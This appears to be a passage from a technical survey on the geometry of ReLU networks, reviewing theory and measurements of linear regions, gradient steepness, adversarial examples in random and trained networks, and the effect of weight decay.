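Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that, for most choices of random weights, a single step along the gradient flips the sign of the output. The length of the step is a constant times the length of x divided by √d, where the constant depends only on the permitted chance of failure. The number of inputs, d, must be large, and the width must be large but less than exponential in a power of d. Daniely and Shacham had shown in 2020 that repeated gradient steps also flip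 the sign when the network has far fewer units than inputs.

The proof must show that the gradient changes little over the whole step. Bubeck and colleagues scale inputs to length √d and distinguish three ranges of distance. Over distances much smaller than 1, the slope of a ReLU network can change abruptly, and they treat this range separately. Up to distances much smaller than √d, the function is essentially linear. The step that flips the sign has length about 1, so it lies within this range. At distances comparable to √d, the function may be complicated.

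The estimate √(2p) shows why the function looks straighter over this distance when there are more inputs. The table gives the number of units, out of 50,000, that switch between active and inactive during a step of length ‖x‖/√d in a random direction.

| Inputs | Units that switch | Share of all units | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 4,900 | 9.7% | about 44% |
| 784 | about 570 | 1.1% | about 15% |
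| 150,528 | about 41 | 0.08% | about 4% |

A step along the gradient is harder to analyse because its direction depends on the same weights that determine which units switch. Bubeck and colleagues avoid this by bounding the change of gradient for all steps up to a certain length at once, but the resulting bound is loose. With 784 inputs, 50,000 units and steps of length 1, their formula allows the gradient to change by about 90, while the gradient itself has a length of only about 0.7 in their scaling. The theorem therefore describes what happens as networks and inputs grow, but gives no useful bound at this size.

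Their experiments cover realistic sizes. For each architecture, they drew 100 random networks and tested each on 100 random inputs. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 units, a single step flipped the sign in every case. The length of the gradient and the smallest step size that worked stayed roughly constant as the number of inputs and the width changed. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but needed more inputs and units before every attempt succeeded.

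Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on the width. They prove that the function is nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around x. Because the gradient depends on the weights, they use the fact that the on/off pattern at x depends on each weight vector only through its component along x, so the other components can be treated as fresh random draws. Their result holds for any width that grows without limit, so even exponentially many hyperplanes make a random network neither more nor less fragile.

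Small changes flip the answer here because a steady slope adds up over many coordinates, as in the linear example with a thousand inputs. The step crosses several hundred hyperplanes, but even if every unit kept its initial state, the output would fall to zero at a distance of 0.58 for an input whose output has typical size. The nearest hyperplane is about 40,000 times closer, at 0.000014. Adding units brings it closer but doesn't change the length of the step. For a random network, the distance to the nearest boundary is therefore a valid lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example, but nearly useless as an estimate.

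Bubeck and colleagues note that a step along the sum of the jumps a·w over all units, on or off, also works. This direction does not depend on the input, so it can serve for many inputs. That would be hard to explain if the sensitivity came from sharp local fluctuations, which would differ from input to input.

### Deeper random networks

In a deep network, a unit that switches in an early layer changes the inputs of all later layers, which could amplify its effect on the gradient. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that in wide networks of fixed depth with random weights, the gradient still stays almost constant throughout a ball around the input, with high probability. They assume zero biases and that no layer is vastly wider than another.

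In the proof, the difference between the gradients at two inputs is a sum with one term per hidden layer. Each term involves only the units in that layer that are active at one input and inactive at the other, multiplied by the slopes of the layers before and after. Random weights keep those slopes moderate, and few units switch in any layer, so every term is small. The narrowest layer up to a given depth matters because it limits the number of directions in which a ball of inputs can spread, and so how many cases the proof has to cover.

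With inputs of length √d, the ball has radius

√(d_min) / (ℓ log d_max)^(80ℓ),

where ℓ is the number of hidden layers and d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest widths, counting the input as a layer. If all widths are similar, this radius is the length of the input divided by a power of a logarithm. In the limit of large widths, that is far longer than the step that flips the sign, which is again of order 1/√d times the length of the input, with a constant that grows exponentially with depth.

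The theorem does not cover networks of practical size, because its proof requires the narrowest layer to have at least about (ℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units. Even with one hidden layer as wide as the input and all other constants set to 1, that is about 10^781 units. The theorem identifies a mechanism, but the evidence for networks of ordinary size comes from experiments, such as those on networks with up to six hidden layers.

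Extreme depth has the opposite effect from what the argument predicts. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the depth is at least d³, where d is the input dimension, and the layers are extremely wide, the output is nearly the same for all inputs of the same length. For d = 784, the depth must be at least 480 million layers. The outputs become similar because each random layer reduces the angle between inputs. Two inputs at right angles are about 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two and about 5 after a hundred.

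In the limit of wide layers, a unit at any depth in such a network still switches 0.5 times on average along a straight path between two perpendicular inputs of equal length. In the hundredth layer, only about 3% of units are in different states at the two ends, and most of the switches come from a minority of units that turn on and off repeatedly. The number of kinks per unit does not fall with depth, yet the function becomes almost constant on inputs of equal length.

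### What random weights leave out

The estimate √(2p) assumes that the jumps have unrelated directions and that many units are on. Training can violate both conditions. In the fragile network of Vardi and colleagues, only one unit is on at each training input, and the short harmful change makes the slope about twenty times as steep. In a random network of the same width, even switching every unit would change the gradient by only about 140% of its length. Training can also make many jumps point the same way, which makes the function steeper even where no unit switches.

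Hanin and Rolnick's upper bounds also hold for correlated weights, as long as the distributions are continuous and the constants C_grad and C_bias are finite. But they point out that nothing guarantees in advance that these constants stay bounded during training. If training gathers many biases around a few values, C_bias grows, and a path can meet more kinks where those units switch. Their count of regions also assumes that no two connections share a weight, which excludes convolutional networks. They expect similar results for those networks but have not checked the details.

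The results on gradient steps hold for any fixed input and most random weights. They do not guarantee that a given network is nearly linear around every input, or around its training inputs. Biases also matter, as Montanari and Wu show with an example in which units switch on only when w·x exceeds 1 and inputs are so short that w·x is always far below 1. All units are then off, and small changes do not affect the output.

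In the lazy regime, a network is so wide that training fits the data while barely moving each weight from its random starting value. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) proves that such networks remain vulnerable to adversarial changes whatever training algorithm produced them, and its proof also relies on near-linearity. The result does not cover networks whose weights move far from their starting values. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training in general preserves the near-linearity of random networks.

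## Measurements: hyperplanes near the inputs of trained networks

Theorems on random networks cannot determine how many hyperplanes lie near the inputs of a trained network. Several groups have counted them, mostly in small networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 greyscale 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits.

### Ways of counting

A program can count the linear pieces along a straight path exactly, one layer at a time. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in the three-unit network with the fourth unit on top, unit 3 switches at the midpoint, so the first layer cuts the path into two pieces. The fourth unit's weighted sum rises linearly from −0.5 to 0.5 on the first piece and falls linearly back to −0.5 on the second. It crosses zero once on each, which makes four pieces in all. For a larger network, the program repeats this step for every piece and every unit of the next layer.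 Unlike sampling points along the path, this method cannot miss a very short piece.

The same splitting works in a plane, where the pieces are polygons, but the number of pieces soon becomes unmanageable with more inputs. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) count regions exactly in two and three dimensions. They start in one region and keep crossing faces into neighboring regions until they find no new ones.

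The easiest quantity to measure around a single input is the distance to the nearest surface. Hanin and Rolnick's formula, the smallest ratio of a unit's weighted sum to the length of its gradient, takes one gradient per unit. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026) uses the same ratio for each unit separately, which is exact only if no earlier unit switches between the input and that unit's surface. The paper also proves that if I surfaces enter a small convex neighbourhood, it contains at least I + 1 linear regions, leaving aside degenerate coincidences. The 690 hyperplanes that pass through the ball of radius 0.01 in the geometric example therefore make at least 691 regions there.

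For a ball or a box in hundreds of dimensions, two approximate methods remain. Sampling shoots random lines from the input and records which surfaces they hit. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many units border a region this way. The lines can miss some surfaces, so the estimate is a lower limit. The other method computes bounds on every unit's weighted sum over the whole ball or box and lists each unit whose bounds include zero. The list contains every unit that can switch, but it may also contain units that cannot, so its length is an upper limit.

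### About one kink per unit along a line

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers on MNIST, to test accuracies between 95% and 98%, and counted the regions along whole lines through the origin and a random training image. They averaged the counts over six training runs with 100 lines each. Before training, every network had nearly one region per unit on such a line, as the theorems on random networks predict. The number fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed within a small factor of the number of units throughout.

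In a plane through training images of a 0, a 1 and a 2, a network with three layers of 64 units had about 40,000 regions, roughly the square of its number of units (192). The regions in the plane also grew at first and shrank later.

The count along a line includes surfaces far from any image. Hanin and Rolnick drew the starting biases from a distribution with standard deviation 0.001. With starting weights of the usual scale and pixel values between 0 and 1, half of the first-layer units switch within 0.02 of the all-black image, and nearly all units in all three layers switch within 1 of it. A typical MNIST image is about 9 from the all-black image, so at the start of training almost all of the "one region per unit" lies in a short stretch with no data. Training can spread the surfaces out quickly. Hanin and Rolnick used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that moves each weight and bias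 by up to roughly the learning rate per step, and their learning rate of 0.001 was as large as a typical starting bias.

Training does not always put kinks where a task needs them, even when a network has roughly as many kinks as units. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three equal hidden layers on piecewise linear functions of one input, and counted a run as successful if the error was at most 0.02 everywhere. The smallest network that succeeded in at least two of three runs had 108 units for a target with four pieces and 144 units for one with 16 pieces. No network succeeded for 24 or 32 pieces, although the largest had 192 units. A single hidden layer of 24 units with hand-chosen weights could compute the 24-piece target exactly. These results depend on the length and method of training, but they are evidence that trained networks do not readily use their hyperplanes to fluctuate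 fast.

### The nearest surface and the far side of the region

Hanin and Rolnick also measured the distance to the nearest surface at 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance in each pixel as the MNIST training images. For a network with N units, this distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. Points from the training and test sets gave similar results.

By the geometric estimate for a random layer with zero biases and an input of length 9, the expected number of hyperplanes within a small distance r is about 2.5rN. The nearest one is then about 0.4/N away, which is the lower end of the measured range. The measured distance to the nearest surface rose by a factor of less than four early in training and later fell part of the way back, in step with the counts along lines.

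To explain this behavior, Hanin and Rolnick speculate that a network may first learn simple patterns, as its regions grow, and then fit individual examples, as they shrink. The distances also vary widely around the average. In a network with four layers of 16 units, they spanned many orders of magnitude, and their distribution changed little between the start of training and the twentieth epoch (pass through the training data).

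As in the geometric example, a region can extend much farther in other directions. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks with three layers of 1,024 units on MNIST images whose pixels ran from −1 to 1. The region around an image is the set of points that satisfy 3,072 linear inequalities, one per unit, and 1,568 more that keep the pixels in range. Because the network is linear inside the region, a standard optimisation program can find the point there where the network gives a chosen class its highest probability. Zhang and Wu did this for each of the ten digits on 1,000 test images.

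| Training | Learning rate | Classes found within one region | Distance to the farthest of the ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.001 | 1.1 | 26.4 |
| Plain | 0.0001 | 8.8 | 23.8 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.001 | 1.1 | 14.9 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.0001 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Dropout | 0.001 | 1.0 | 25.3 |
| Dropout | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 25.4 |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. All six networks classified between 97.5% and 98.3% of the test images correctly.

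A distance of 24 becomes 12 on the scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the typical distance between two images of random pixels. If the range that Hanin and Rolnick measured also holds for 3,072 units, the nearest surface is between 0.0001 and 0.0005 away, and a plain network's region extends tens of thousands of times farther in some directions than it does toward that surface. With the small learning rate, one linear function gave nearly nine different answers within a single region.

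Zhang and Wu take this as evidence against the idea that two inputs in the same region are unlikely to receive different classes. Hanin and Rolnick had applied that idea to inputs closer together than the usual distance to a surface. The points in the table are far apart, so the heuristic may still hold at short range. However, the finding shows that a trained network can assign different classes to two distant inputs with no hyperplane between them.

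If the results of Fan and colleagues are typical, most units do not border the region containing a given image. They call a region simple if it has fewer than half as many faces as the network has units, and report that regions are simple both before and after training, although special weights can produce a region that every unit borders. Their method finds only the faces that random lines hit, so it could miss small faces and make some regions look simpler than they are.

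### Which units could switch near an image

Robustness verifiers try to prove that a network's answer stays the same throughout a given box of inputs. A unit is unstable if its bounds allow it to be on at one point of the box and off at another. Each unstable unit can double the number of cases to check, so C unstable units leave at most 2^C on/off patterns.

The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Suppose an input x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and two first-layer units output max(0, x + 1) and max(0, x + 2). The first output then lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the second between 1.5 and 2.5. A second-layer unit takes the second output minus the first, minus 0.5, which is always 0.5 because x cancels. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest value of one output with the highest of the other and gets a range from −0.5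 to 1.5. This range includes zero, so the method counts the unit as unstable although it never switches.

Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, reduce this error for balls. Their method goes through the network layer by layer and keeps two kinds of information:

- For a unit that computes one linear function over the whole ball, it keeps the slope of that function. It adds up such slopes before taking their length, so the x in the example cancels and the unit counts as stable.
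- For any other unit, it keeps only a limit on how much the output can change, and adds these limits as if all the worst cases occurred together.

In the first layer, the method agrees with the exact test for a ball. It gets worse in later layers, because even a unit that stays on no longer computes a single linear function once one of its inputs can switch.

To see how large the error becomes, we can apply both methods to a random network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, zero biases and weights initialized at the usual scale, at an image of 784 uniformly random pixels. We compare the results with the best available estimate, which treats the network as linear near the image. This is reasonable for random weights and short distances. The figures are the shares of units that could switch.

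| Hidden layer | Ball of radius 0.01, linear estimate | Ball, method of Zhu and colleagues | Box of half-side 0.01, linear estimate | Box, interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4% | 1.4% | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 1.4% | 1.9% | 30% | all |
| Third | 1.4% | 33% | 30% | all |

Interval arithmetic is exact for the first layer, but by the second layer its bounds are already about seven times as wide as the typical weighted sum. In the deeper layers of an ordinary network, many units can therefore be listed as unstable because of loose bounds as much as nearby surfaces. Verification programs often use tighter bounds, but the number of unstable units they list is still an upper limit on the number that actually switch within the region.

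Zhu and colleagues applied their method to networks with two and three hidden layers that learned to tell the digit 0 from the digit 4 in images reduced to 6 × 6 pixels. They took 1,000 points each from the training images, the test images and two kinds of random image, and after every second epoch they bounded the number of regions in a ball of radius 0.4 around each point. The bound fell in the first several epochs and then rose, as Hanin and Rolnick's counts had. At the same time, the number of points whose ball contained no surface increased, and for those points the method is exact. The average bound is a rougher measure because it averages 2^C. One more unstable unit doubles a point's contribution, so the points with the most unstable units dominate the average.

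These measurements do not count the surfaces that enter a small box around a trained network's test images, so we have to extrapolate. If a network had N = 50,000 units and their surfaces lay around an MNIST image at the density that Hanin and Rolnick measured, with the nearest between 0.4/N and 1.5/N away, a ball of radius 0.01 would meet roughly 330 to 1,250 surfaces. If the gradients of the weighted sums were also spread over the pixels as evenly as random weights are, a box of half-side 0.01 would meet roughly 7,000 to 26,000. The geometric estimate for a random layer and an image of this length was about 51% of the surfaces, or 25,500.

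These figures could be wrong because the networks in the experiments were much smaller, and because distances near 0.0001 may not predict what happens across a box whose corners are 0.28 away. A unit whose gradient depends on only a few pixels is also less likely to have its surface in the box, because the box extends hardly farther toward that surface than a ball does. Still, training would have to change the density or the gradients a great deal to leave only a few dozen surfaces in the box. The second step of the argument, that thousands of hyperplanes pass close to an input, is therefore probably right for trained networks too, even for a box far smaller than the unit cube.

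### Near the data and away from it

The surfaces between linear regions might be denser near the data, where the network has to distinguish classes, or sparser there. In *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, Tiwari and Konidaris (2023) trained a ReLU network with random labels on MetFaces, a collection of painted and sculpted faces. They used an image generator to make pairs of faces, together with 100 intermediate images that also look like faces. They then measured the density of linear regions along two paths between each pair, one through the intermediate images and one straight across input space, where most points do not look like faces. The density was significantly lower on the path through the faces.

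If hyperplanes were randomly oriented with uniform density, the number of crossings per unit of length would not depend on the shape of the path. The difference therefore implies that the surfaces are either sparser near faces or more nearly parallel to the directions in which faces vary. The count may be too low, because Tiwari and Konidaris searched numerically for a point where each unit's weighted sum is zero, and such a search can miss further crossings when a deeper unit switches several times.

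They also trained small networks of 26 units on a periodic function along two curves, a circle and a tractrix (a curve with a sharp cusp). The number of regions along each curve stayed close to 26 throughout training, so the one-per-unit rule also held on curved paths, though with slightly different constants for the two curves. Placing the circle in a space with more input dimensions made no difference.

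Other comparisons had different results. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the nearest surface was about as close to random points as to real images. Zhu and colleagues found more regions in the balls around training images than around arbitrary points. Zhang and Wu measured the largest ball that fits into a region and found that regions around test images were usually wider than regions on the boundary between an image and the average image of another class.

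These results are compatible because "away from the data" means something different in each. Random pixels usually make a longer vector than a digit does, and hyperplanes that pass near the origin are farther apart at longer vectors. This could explain the result of Zhu and colleagues even if hyperplanes are not drawn to the data. A point halfway between two digits lies where the network has to change its answer. The measurements indicate that trained networks have somewhat fewer surfaces around real images than between classes, but not that real images lie in large empty areas.

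### Training methods that move the surfaces

Networks with almost the same accuracy can have very different regions around their inputs. In Zhang and Wu's comparison, batch normalisation produced the regions with the smallest inner balls, and the table above shows that it also shortened the regions. Dropout mainly narrowed the regions at the boundaries between classes. A path of length 0.2 in a random direction from a test image usually crossed more regions in the networks trained with batch normalisation or the smaller learning rate. In a random network of this size with zero biases, about seven of the 3,072 units would switch on or off along such a path.

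Zhang and Wu also measured the angles between the surfaces by comparing the gradients of all 3,072 weighted sums at one image. In random networks with many inputs, two gradients are nearly at right angles. After training, the gradients in deeper layers pointed in increasingly similar directions, and more so with dropout or the larger learning rate. Batch normalisation kept the gradients closer to right angles. They show results for one image but say that almost all others had the same pattern.

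This departs from the geometric estimate, in which no straight walk could cross more than about 4,500 of the 15,000 hyperplanes that enter the small box. One walk can cross many surfaces together if they are nearly parallel. Alignment also removes the reason to expect the resulting changes of slope to cancel, but they may still not add up, because the output weights can have opposite signs. In Zhang and Wu's networks, the gradient that separates the two most likely classes stayed similar from one nearby region to the next.

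Wei and colleagues try to pull surfaces towards the training data by adding a penalty on the size of all weighted sums to the training error. The penalty is strongest at the start of training and fades out later. On small artificial data sets, this increased the number of regions and improved the results. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it raised early accuracy and left final accuracy about the same or slightly higher. Croce and colleagues instead aim to enlarge the linear regions around training points to improve robustness.

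If the penalty works as intended, surfaces close to the data do not visibly reduce accuracy. But a small weighted sum does not guarantee that a surface is near the input, because scaling down a first-layer unit's weights and bias together shrinks the sum without moving the hyperplane. Exact counts on the artificial data show that the number of regions did increase there. For the ImageNet networks, the evidence is a change in accuracy rather than a count of regions.

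### Fewer regions in recent experiments

The number of linear regions also depends on the training task. Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels, for example to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) compared it with ordinary training by counting the exact number of regions in a plane through images from three classes. On MNIST, the ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions and 88.0% accuracy, while SimCLR, a self-supervised method, had 4,297 regions and 83.5% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits, the classifier had 78,178 regions and 80.1% accuracy, while SimCLR had 8,080 regions and 75.7% accuracy.

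The self-supervised networks were less accurate in nearly every comparison, in some cases by 20 percentage points, although Muthivhi and van Zyl describe the accuracies as comparable. One of their comparisons at nearly equal accuracy is more informative. On MNIST, a method that uses labels needed about 7,200 regions to reach 83.7%, while SimCLR needed 4,297 to reach 83.5%, a difference of less than a factor of two.

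They also removed a part of one self-supervised method that prevents the network from giving nearly the same output for every image. Within about 150 training steps, only about 5% of the initial regions were left in the plane. So a network can have few regions in the plane without having learned anything useful.

Something similar may explain the most surprising recent result. Qi and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units to reproduce random labels, and counted all regions in a square around the data. More training points make this task harder because the network has to memorise each random label.

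| Training points | Regions at the start | After 10 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 938 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 949 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,030 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 824 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 796 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 838 | 41 |

The number of regions dropped in the first ten epochs in every row. With up to 2,000 points, it then rose above its starting value, and it was highest with 500 points. With 10,000 points, it fell to 41, and the network formed no useful boundary between the classes. Qi and colleagues call the decline expressivity saturation.

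The network has only about 2,300 weights and biases, so it has no realistic chance of memorising 10,000 random labels. It can still get a low error by outputting something close to an even guess everywhere, which needs hardly any kinks. On this reading, the collapse reflects a failure to learn, and the network may well use more regions on harder tasks that it can still learn. The number of regions also depends on the training method. For 5,000 points after 10,000 epochs, it was 452 with Adam and 962 with plain stochastic gradient descent.

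The effect was weaker with three inputs over the 100 epochs that Qi and colleagues measured. The network with three layers of 32 units started with about 12,657 regions and ended with 12,209 for 10,000 points and 6,163 for 100,000 points.

In 2024, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk tracked the density of regions over much longer training. They studied grokking, in which a network begins to classify new examples correctly long after it has fitted the training examples. According to Muthivhi and van Zyl, this late improvement occurs when the local density of regions falls. Patel and Montúfar, whom Qi and colleagues cite, also measure the density of regions over the distribution of inputs, and relate it to what the network learns in its hidden layers. In both studies the number of units is fixed during training, so any change in density comes from surfaces moving towards or away from the data,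 or from units that stop switching near the data.

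## Measurements: how steep trained networks are, with and without weight decay

Thousands of surfaces probably pass close to an image in a large trained network, but they do not determine how steep the output is there. Researchers measure steepness by computing gradients at data points, searching for steeper points, and calculating upper bounds from the weights.

### How far apart the bounds lie

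A classifier with ten classes has ten outputs, so its input gradient is a matrix with one row per class, called the Jacobian. The largest singular value of the Jacobian at an input is the greatest rate at which the output vector can change there. The maximum of this value over many images is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, because the network may be steeper at other inputs.

Multiplying the sizes of the layers' weight matrices gives an upper bound on how steep the network is, as in the theorems on weight decay. Here a matrix's size is its spectral norm, or largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input.

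Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared these bounds on a small network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on 45 points from three overlapping classes. The steepest gradient at a training point was 135.8. The steepest among a million points spread over the input square was 144.2, and the product of the layer norms was 389.1. The steepest places lay along the boundary between classes, close to training points, so the maximum over the training points was within 6% of the maximum over the million points.

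The gap grows with depth. For ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier of ImageNet photographs, the two bounds lie about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The upper bound is already around 10^27 before training. This bound, the product of the layers' norms, is loose because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. If one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, the product of the norms is 100 but the true slope is 1. Overestimating the slope by a factor of 6.3 per layer gives a total excess of about 10^40 over 50 layers.

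For the smaller ResNet18, the steepest gradient over all 1.2 million ImageNet training images was about 280. Khromov and Singh then measured the gradient halfway between every pair of the 1,000 images with the steepest gradients. The distribution of gradient sizes shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. They conclude that the lower bound is much closer than the upper bound to the network's steepness around its data. Sampling could still miss a very narrow spike.

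An upper bound this loose cannot guarantee that the network's answer stays the same over a useful distance. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013), the first paper on adversarial examples, lists the norms of the eight layers in the image classifier AlexNet, which range from 2.75 to 11. Their product is about 790,000. If the correct class leads by 10, this bound rules out a change of answer only for perturbations shorter than 0.000009, even if we ignore the normalisation layers. The paper's search fooled AlexNet with perturbations of length about 2.5. Methods with tighter certified bounds exist, but Khromov and Singh point out that the computation required mostly restricts them to small data sets.

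### Near the training data and away from it

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured the gradient and the number of unit switches along three kinds of closed path through input space. The first was a random ellipse, which almost certainly passes nowhere near a real image. The second passed through three MNIST training images of the same digit, and the third through three of different digits. In a network that classified every training image correctly, the gradient and the density of switches were both uniform along random ellipses and dropped sharply near the training images. Both were higher between images of different digits than between images of the same digit.

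The drop in the gradient is hard to interpret because Novak and colleagues differentiated the class probabilities rather than the raw outputs. With two classes, the slope of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the raw outputs. This factor is 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. A network with p = 0.99 on its training images and p = 0.5 away from them would therefore show a 25-fold drop even if its raw outputs were equally steep everywhere. The drop in the density of switches does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that the function is simpler near the data.

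The same study trained thousands of networks to fit their training images. Networks with smaller gradients generalised better on every data set. The number of switches did not predict generalisation across networks of different sizes, because larger networks have more units to switch. In pairs of networks that differed in a single setting, smaller gradients and better generalisation were associated with true labels, altered copies of the training images, ReLUs instead of a saturating activation, and training on small batches. These comparisons did not include weight decay.

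Fewer surfaces near the data do not always go with better results, as Wei and colleagues found in 2026 on small artificial data sets.

### How quickly the gradient changes direction

The argument under test concerns both how large the slope is and how fast it changes. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how fast it changes in networks with random starting weights. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2, using networks with one input and 200 units per hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring points had similar slopes. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, with no visible relation between neighbours.

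The gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit on it is on. Suppose that for two unrelated inputs, half of the units in each layer are on at each input, and a quarter are on at both. Then each layer halves the fraction of the first input's paths that also contribute at the second, so the correlation between the two gradients after L layers is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

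Residual networks add each layer's output to its input, which leaves a direct route that no unit can switch off. The correlation then falls as (3/4)^L over L layers, reaching 0.06 after ten. With batch normalisation and each layer's contribution scaled by β, it falls more slowly, as about 1/(β√L). For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 at β = 0.1 and 0.1 at β = 1.

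These figures do not apply to an image and a slightly altered copy. If a share p of the units in each layer switches between two inputs, the same counting gives a correlation of (1 − p)^L after L layers. On the random walk of length 0.28 in the earlier example, p was 0.0055, so the correlation would be 0.95 after ten layers and about 0.6 after a hundred. Batch normalisation can make p much larger in deep plain networks. Without it, most units in the fiftieth layer of Balduzzi's network stayed either on or off across the whole grid, while with it they switched on and off erratically.

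Shattered gradients make the output jagged at a very small scale but don't change it much overall, because a large change needs a slope that persists. With the usual starting weights, the gradient has a typical size of 1 at any depth. If it stayed at 1 from −2 to 2, the output would rise by 4. If it took an unrelated value at each of the 256 grid points, the contributions would mostly cancel and the output would change by only about 0.25.

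Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training but did not measure it. They tested starting networks with their units in pairs whose kinks cancel, which makes the network exactly linear at first. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, plain networks that started this way trained about as well as residual networks at up to 198 layers. Ordinary ReLU networks of that depth did worse than a linear classifier. This suggests that very deep networks train well only when their slopes are not shattered at the start.

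*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) proves that normalised networks can be much steeper than this at particular inputs. For suitable weights, the largest ratio of output change to input change grows exponentially with depth. The experiments use weights chosen greedily, layer by layer, to produce this growth, and compare a specially constructed pair of inputs with pairs that differ by Gaussian noise. Such a network is a worst case, like the sawtooth, and is weak evidence about the networks that training produces.

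### Width, depth and training time

A wider network has more hyperplanes, so by this argument its function should be steeper. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation. The table gives one training run per width. The number of ReLU units follows from the architecture.

| Width | ReLU units | Steepest gradient at a training image | Steepest gradient after a search of length up to 0.5 | Largest output change per unit of distance in that search |
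|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23,040 | 148 | 140 | 118 |
| 7 | 32,256 | 634 | 658 | 507 |
| 10 | 46,080 | 756 | 739 | 601 |
| 20 | 92,160 | 172 | 173 | 141 |
| 30 | 138,240 | 124 | 129 | 103 |
| 40 | 184,320 | 106 | 102 | 87 |

The steepness peaks near the width, between 11 and 12, at which the network has about as many parameters as training images and can only just fit the data. Wider networks are less steep. The network of width 40 has four times as many units as the network of width 10 but is a seventh as steep. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports the same rise and fall, in both the lower and the upper bound, for other convolutional and residual networks. The pattern agrees with Bubeck and Sellke's theorem that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many parameters.

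Depth has the opposite effect. Khromov and Singh trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 short signals with 40 values each. From two layers to five, the steepest gradient at a training point grew about sixfold, roughly with the square of the depth. Before training, it fell about tenfold over the same range, so measuring only the untrained networks would have led to the wrong prediction.

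Networks also get steeper as they train. In a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, the steepest gradient at a training point grew 63-fold during training, and with 65,536 units it grew 40-fold. Part of this growth comes from the outputs getting larger, which keeps lowering the cross-entropy loss even when the network's answers stay the same. But the gradient also grew with squared error, which holds the outputs near fixed targets. When Khromov and Singh trained a ResNet50 with a weight decay of 0.0001, the steepest gradient still grew roughly as the square root of training time in the last 30 epochs.

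Networks became steeper as the share of random labels grew, until they could no longer memorise the labels, and then became gentler. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues in 2026 that the number of regions collapsed when a small network was trained on too many random labels.

### Changing only the regulariser

A smaller gradient does not by itself make a network more robust to small perturbations. Halving the output weights halves the gradient, but it also halves the margin between the correct class's score and the next highest, so the distance to the nearest misclassified input stays the same. A useful comparison of networks therefore needs the accuracy, the gradient and the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.

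The clearest measurements of adversarial distance at different weight decay strengths are also the oldest, and they use networks without hidden units. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on MNIST, each with a different penalty, and measured the distortion (the root-mean-square change per pixel) at which their search fooled the classifier on every training image. Multiplying the distortion by 28, the square root of the number of pixels, gives the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

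| Weight decay λ | Test error | Distortion | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |

Increasing λ by a factor of 10,000 a little more than doubled the distance and nearly tripled the test error. Scaling the weights down leaves the distance unchanged, so weight decay must have increased it by changing the weights' relative sizes.

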